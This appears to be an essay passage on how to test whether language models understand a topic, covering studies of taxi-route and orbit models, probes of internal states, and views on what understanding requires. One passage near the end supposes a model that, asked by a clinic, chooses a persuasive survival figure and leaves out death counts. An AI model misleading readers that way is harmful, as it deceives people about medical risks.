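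A test of understanding has to check the model's answers for consistency and also compare them with the real structure of the topic. A consistent set of answers can still be wrong, as the misled reader's theory about early detection was.

### Does a model that gives good directions have a map?

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, using a case where they knew the structure exactly. They trained models from scratch on directions between pickup and drop-off points from New York taxi data, without giving them a map. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" and "east". One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths, and a third from random walks through the streets.

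The models gave excellent directions, and the one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path 97% of the time between pairs of places it hadn't seen in training. But Vafa and colleagues argue that making legal next moves is weak evidence that a model has a map. In a game where players drop disks into seven columns, each 1,000 spaces high, until the board is full, a program that ignored the board and chose a column at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

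They therefore tested longer sequences of turns for two properties, which they call compression and distinction. Compression means that the model allows the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. Distinction means that when two routes lead to different situations, the model captures which continuations are legal after one but not the other. Precision is the share of the differences in the model's output that are real, and recall is the share of real differences that the model captures.

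| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | about 100% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The researchers drew the map that best fitted the random-walk model's routes, and it included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. A model that had a good map but made occasional errors might also produce a strange drawing, so they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one.

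The practical effects appeared when the researchers added detours, giving each of the model's turns a fixed chance of being replaced with another legal one. With a 1% chance, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%, and with a 10% chance it fell to 8%. The random-walk model still gave valid routes nearly 100% of the time with a 10% chance, and 74% of the time when three-quarters of its turns were replaced.

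The low scores may partly reflect how the models were trained. The tests counted a turn as allowed only if the model gave it a probability above 1%, and training on shortest routes does little to raise legal but roundabout turns above that threshold. The random-walk model also handled most detours well despite scoring 50% on compression, which complicates the idea that a coherent map is necessary.

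Vafa and colleagues found similar problems in eight general language models. They gave the models puzzles about where three people sit, and tested whether the models judged further clues the same way after different sets of clues that allowed the same arrangements. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 21% on this test, called compression. Qwen 1.5 110B scored highest, at 53%, although the paper's text says no model exceeded 40%. These models are now at least two years old.

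### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

Kepler could predict where a planet would be by fitting an ellipse to its path. Newton's laws explain why the path is an ellipse, and they also apply to problems other than orbits. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained on planetary orbits had learned anything like Newton's laws. A model that had learned them should rely on them when given only a few examples of a new task.

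Vafa and colleagues' model predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples showing the gravitational force on a planet. It predicted other forces poorly. Its predictions implied a law of gravity nothing like Newton's, and that law changed with the data. They conclude that the model had learned shortcuts for particular tasks.

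Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the cause was how the model had been set up. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the model began with no information about which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. A model given a long stretch of the planet's past positions then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When they restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newtonian forces.

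So the earlier failure doesn't show that this type of model can't learn physical laws. But Liu and colleagues knew which law they were looking for, and restricting the model to recent positions matches a feature of that law. They argue, though, that their changes are simple and contain little information about gravity. It is also unclear how far either result applies to chatbots, which have read explanations of Newton's laws and don't have to discover them from coordinates.

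### What a model's internal states can show

Researchers can also look for understanding inside a model, often by training a simple program, called a probe, to read some fact from the model's internal activity. In the taxi study, probes correctly identified the current intersection 91% to 99% of the time, even in the models that did badly on compression and distinction. A model can therefore contain a fact without using it consistently. In their work on orbits, Vafa and colleagues add that when a probe can read several different descriptions of a situation from the same model, it can't show which of them the model uses.

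Better evidence comes from changing a model's internal activity and seeing whether its answers change accordingly. Zhang and Lu tried inserting information about the starting fact into parts of their models, but this didn't help the way stating the fact in the prompt did. That suggests the problem was more than missing information, but they may have inserted it in the wrong place.

In the orbit studies, a probe that finds nothing doesn't prove that the model lacks the information, because the model may store it in a form the probe can't read. Liu and colleagues, for instance, found that a probe that looks for straight-line relationships recovered positions poorly from the original model, but they acknowledged that the model could in principle have stored positions in a more complicated way. Whether or not a probe finds something, its result can't replace tests of what the model does with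 new problems.

### What passing the tests would establish

Hills views understanding as a set of abilities. On this view, a model that could follow, give and extend explanations of screening across enough varied cases would meet the requirements for understanding it. A model that failed some of the tests would show partial understanding, since Hills allows for degrees. GPT-4o had some of the abilities needed to understand the ABAB rhyme scheme, since it could explain the scheme and recognise a failed rhyme, but it lacked another.

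Others think understanding requires a causal model of the world. Liu and colleagues describe world models as "causal abstractions" that let an agent predict events and grasp what governs them. On this view, behaviour is only evidence of understanding, because good predictions can come from something other than a causal model, as they did with the orbits. Suppose two systems gave identical answers to every question about screening, but one worked them out from the number of harmless cases and the other looked them up in an enormous table. Someone who defines understanding by abilities has little reason to treat the two differently, while those who require a causal model would say that only the first understands.

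In practice, no evaluator can ask every question, so both sides would have reason to care how the model produces its answers. A model that works them out is more likely to be right about a case nobody has tested.

A third position is that no test of a language model's behaviour could establish understanding. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that meaning and accountability belong only to the human side of a conversation with a model. Its argument is based on what is required to take part in a "language game", Wittgenstein's term for a shared practice in which words get their meaning, so better technology would not change the conclusion. The paper attributes a weaker claim to Yann LeCun, that language models lack grounding, planning and interaction with the physical world, but that systems with a different design could have them.

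*Language Models Model Language* (2025) takes the opposite side in a related dispute about linguistic competence. It argues that many linguists dismiss the competence of language models as an illusion because the models don't fit established theories, and that the linguists should revise the theories instead. This argument is stronger against a critic whose theory predicted that models would fail at tasks they now perform than against *Asymmetric Communication*, which makes no such prediction. An evaluator therefore can't use *Asymmetric Communication* to predict which questions a model will get wrong. Its claim about accountability is of more practical use, because it implies that people would remain responsible for a misleading answer however well the model did on tests.

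### When the model and the reader come apart

A model that passed all these tests could still mislead. If a clinic that sells screening asked it for a persuasive answer, the model could use its understanding of why survival rates exaggerate the benefit to choose the 90% figure and leave out the death counts. Readers would then wrongly believe that screening saves 30 people in every 100.

The reverse is also possible. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) describes models that explain how to compare decimals "with textbook precision" but can't do it reliably. Claude Sonnet 4's explanation included a correct worked example showing that 9.90 is greater than 9.11. A child who followed that explanation could learn to compare decimals, including ones that the model gets wrong.

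She is more likely to run into trouble if she asks the model to check her work. Claude, for example, gave a correct answer about third cousins and then marked it as a mistake. A model's explanation can be as useful as a good textbook page, but a tutor also has to respond to answers that nobody wrote down in advance. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can tutor therefore has to test whether it can apply the concept, even if readers do well after reading its explanations.
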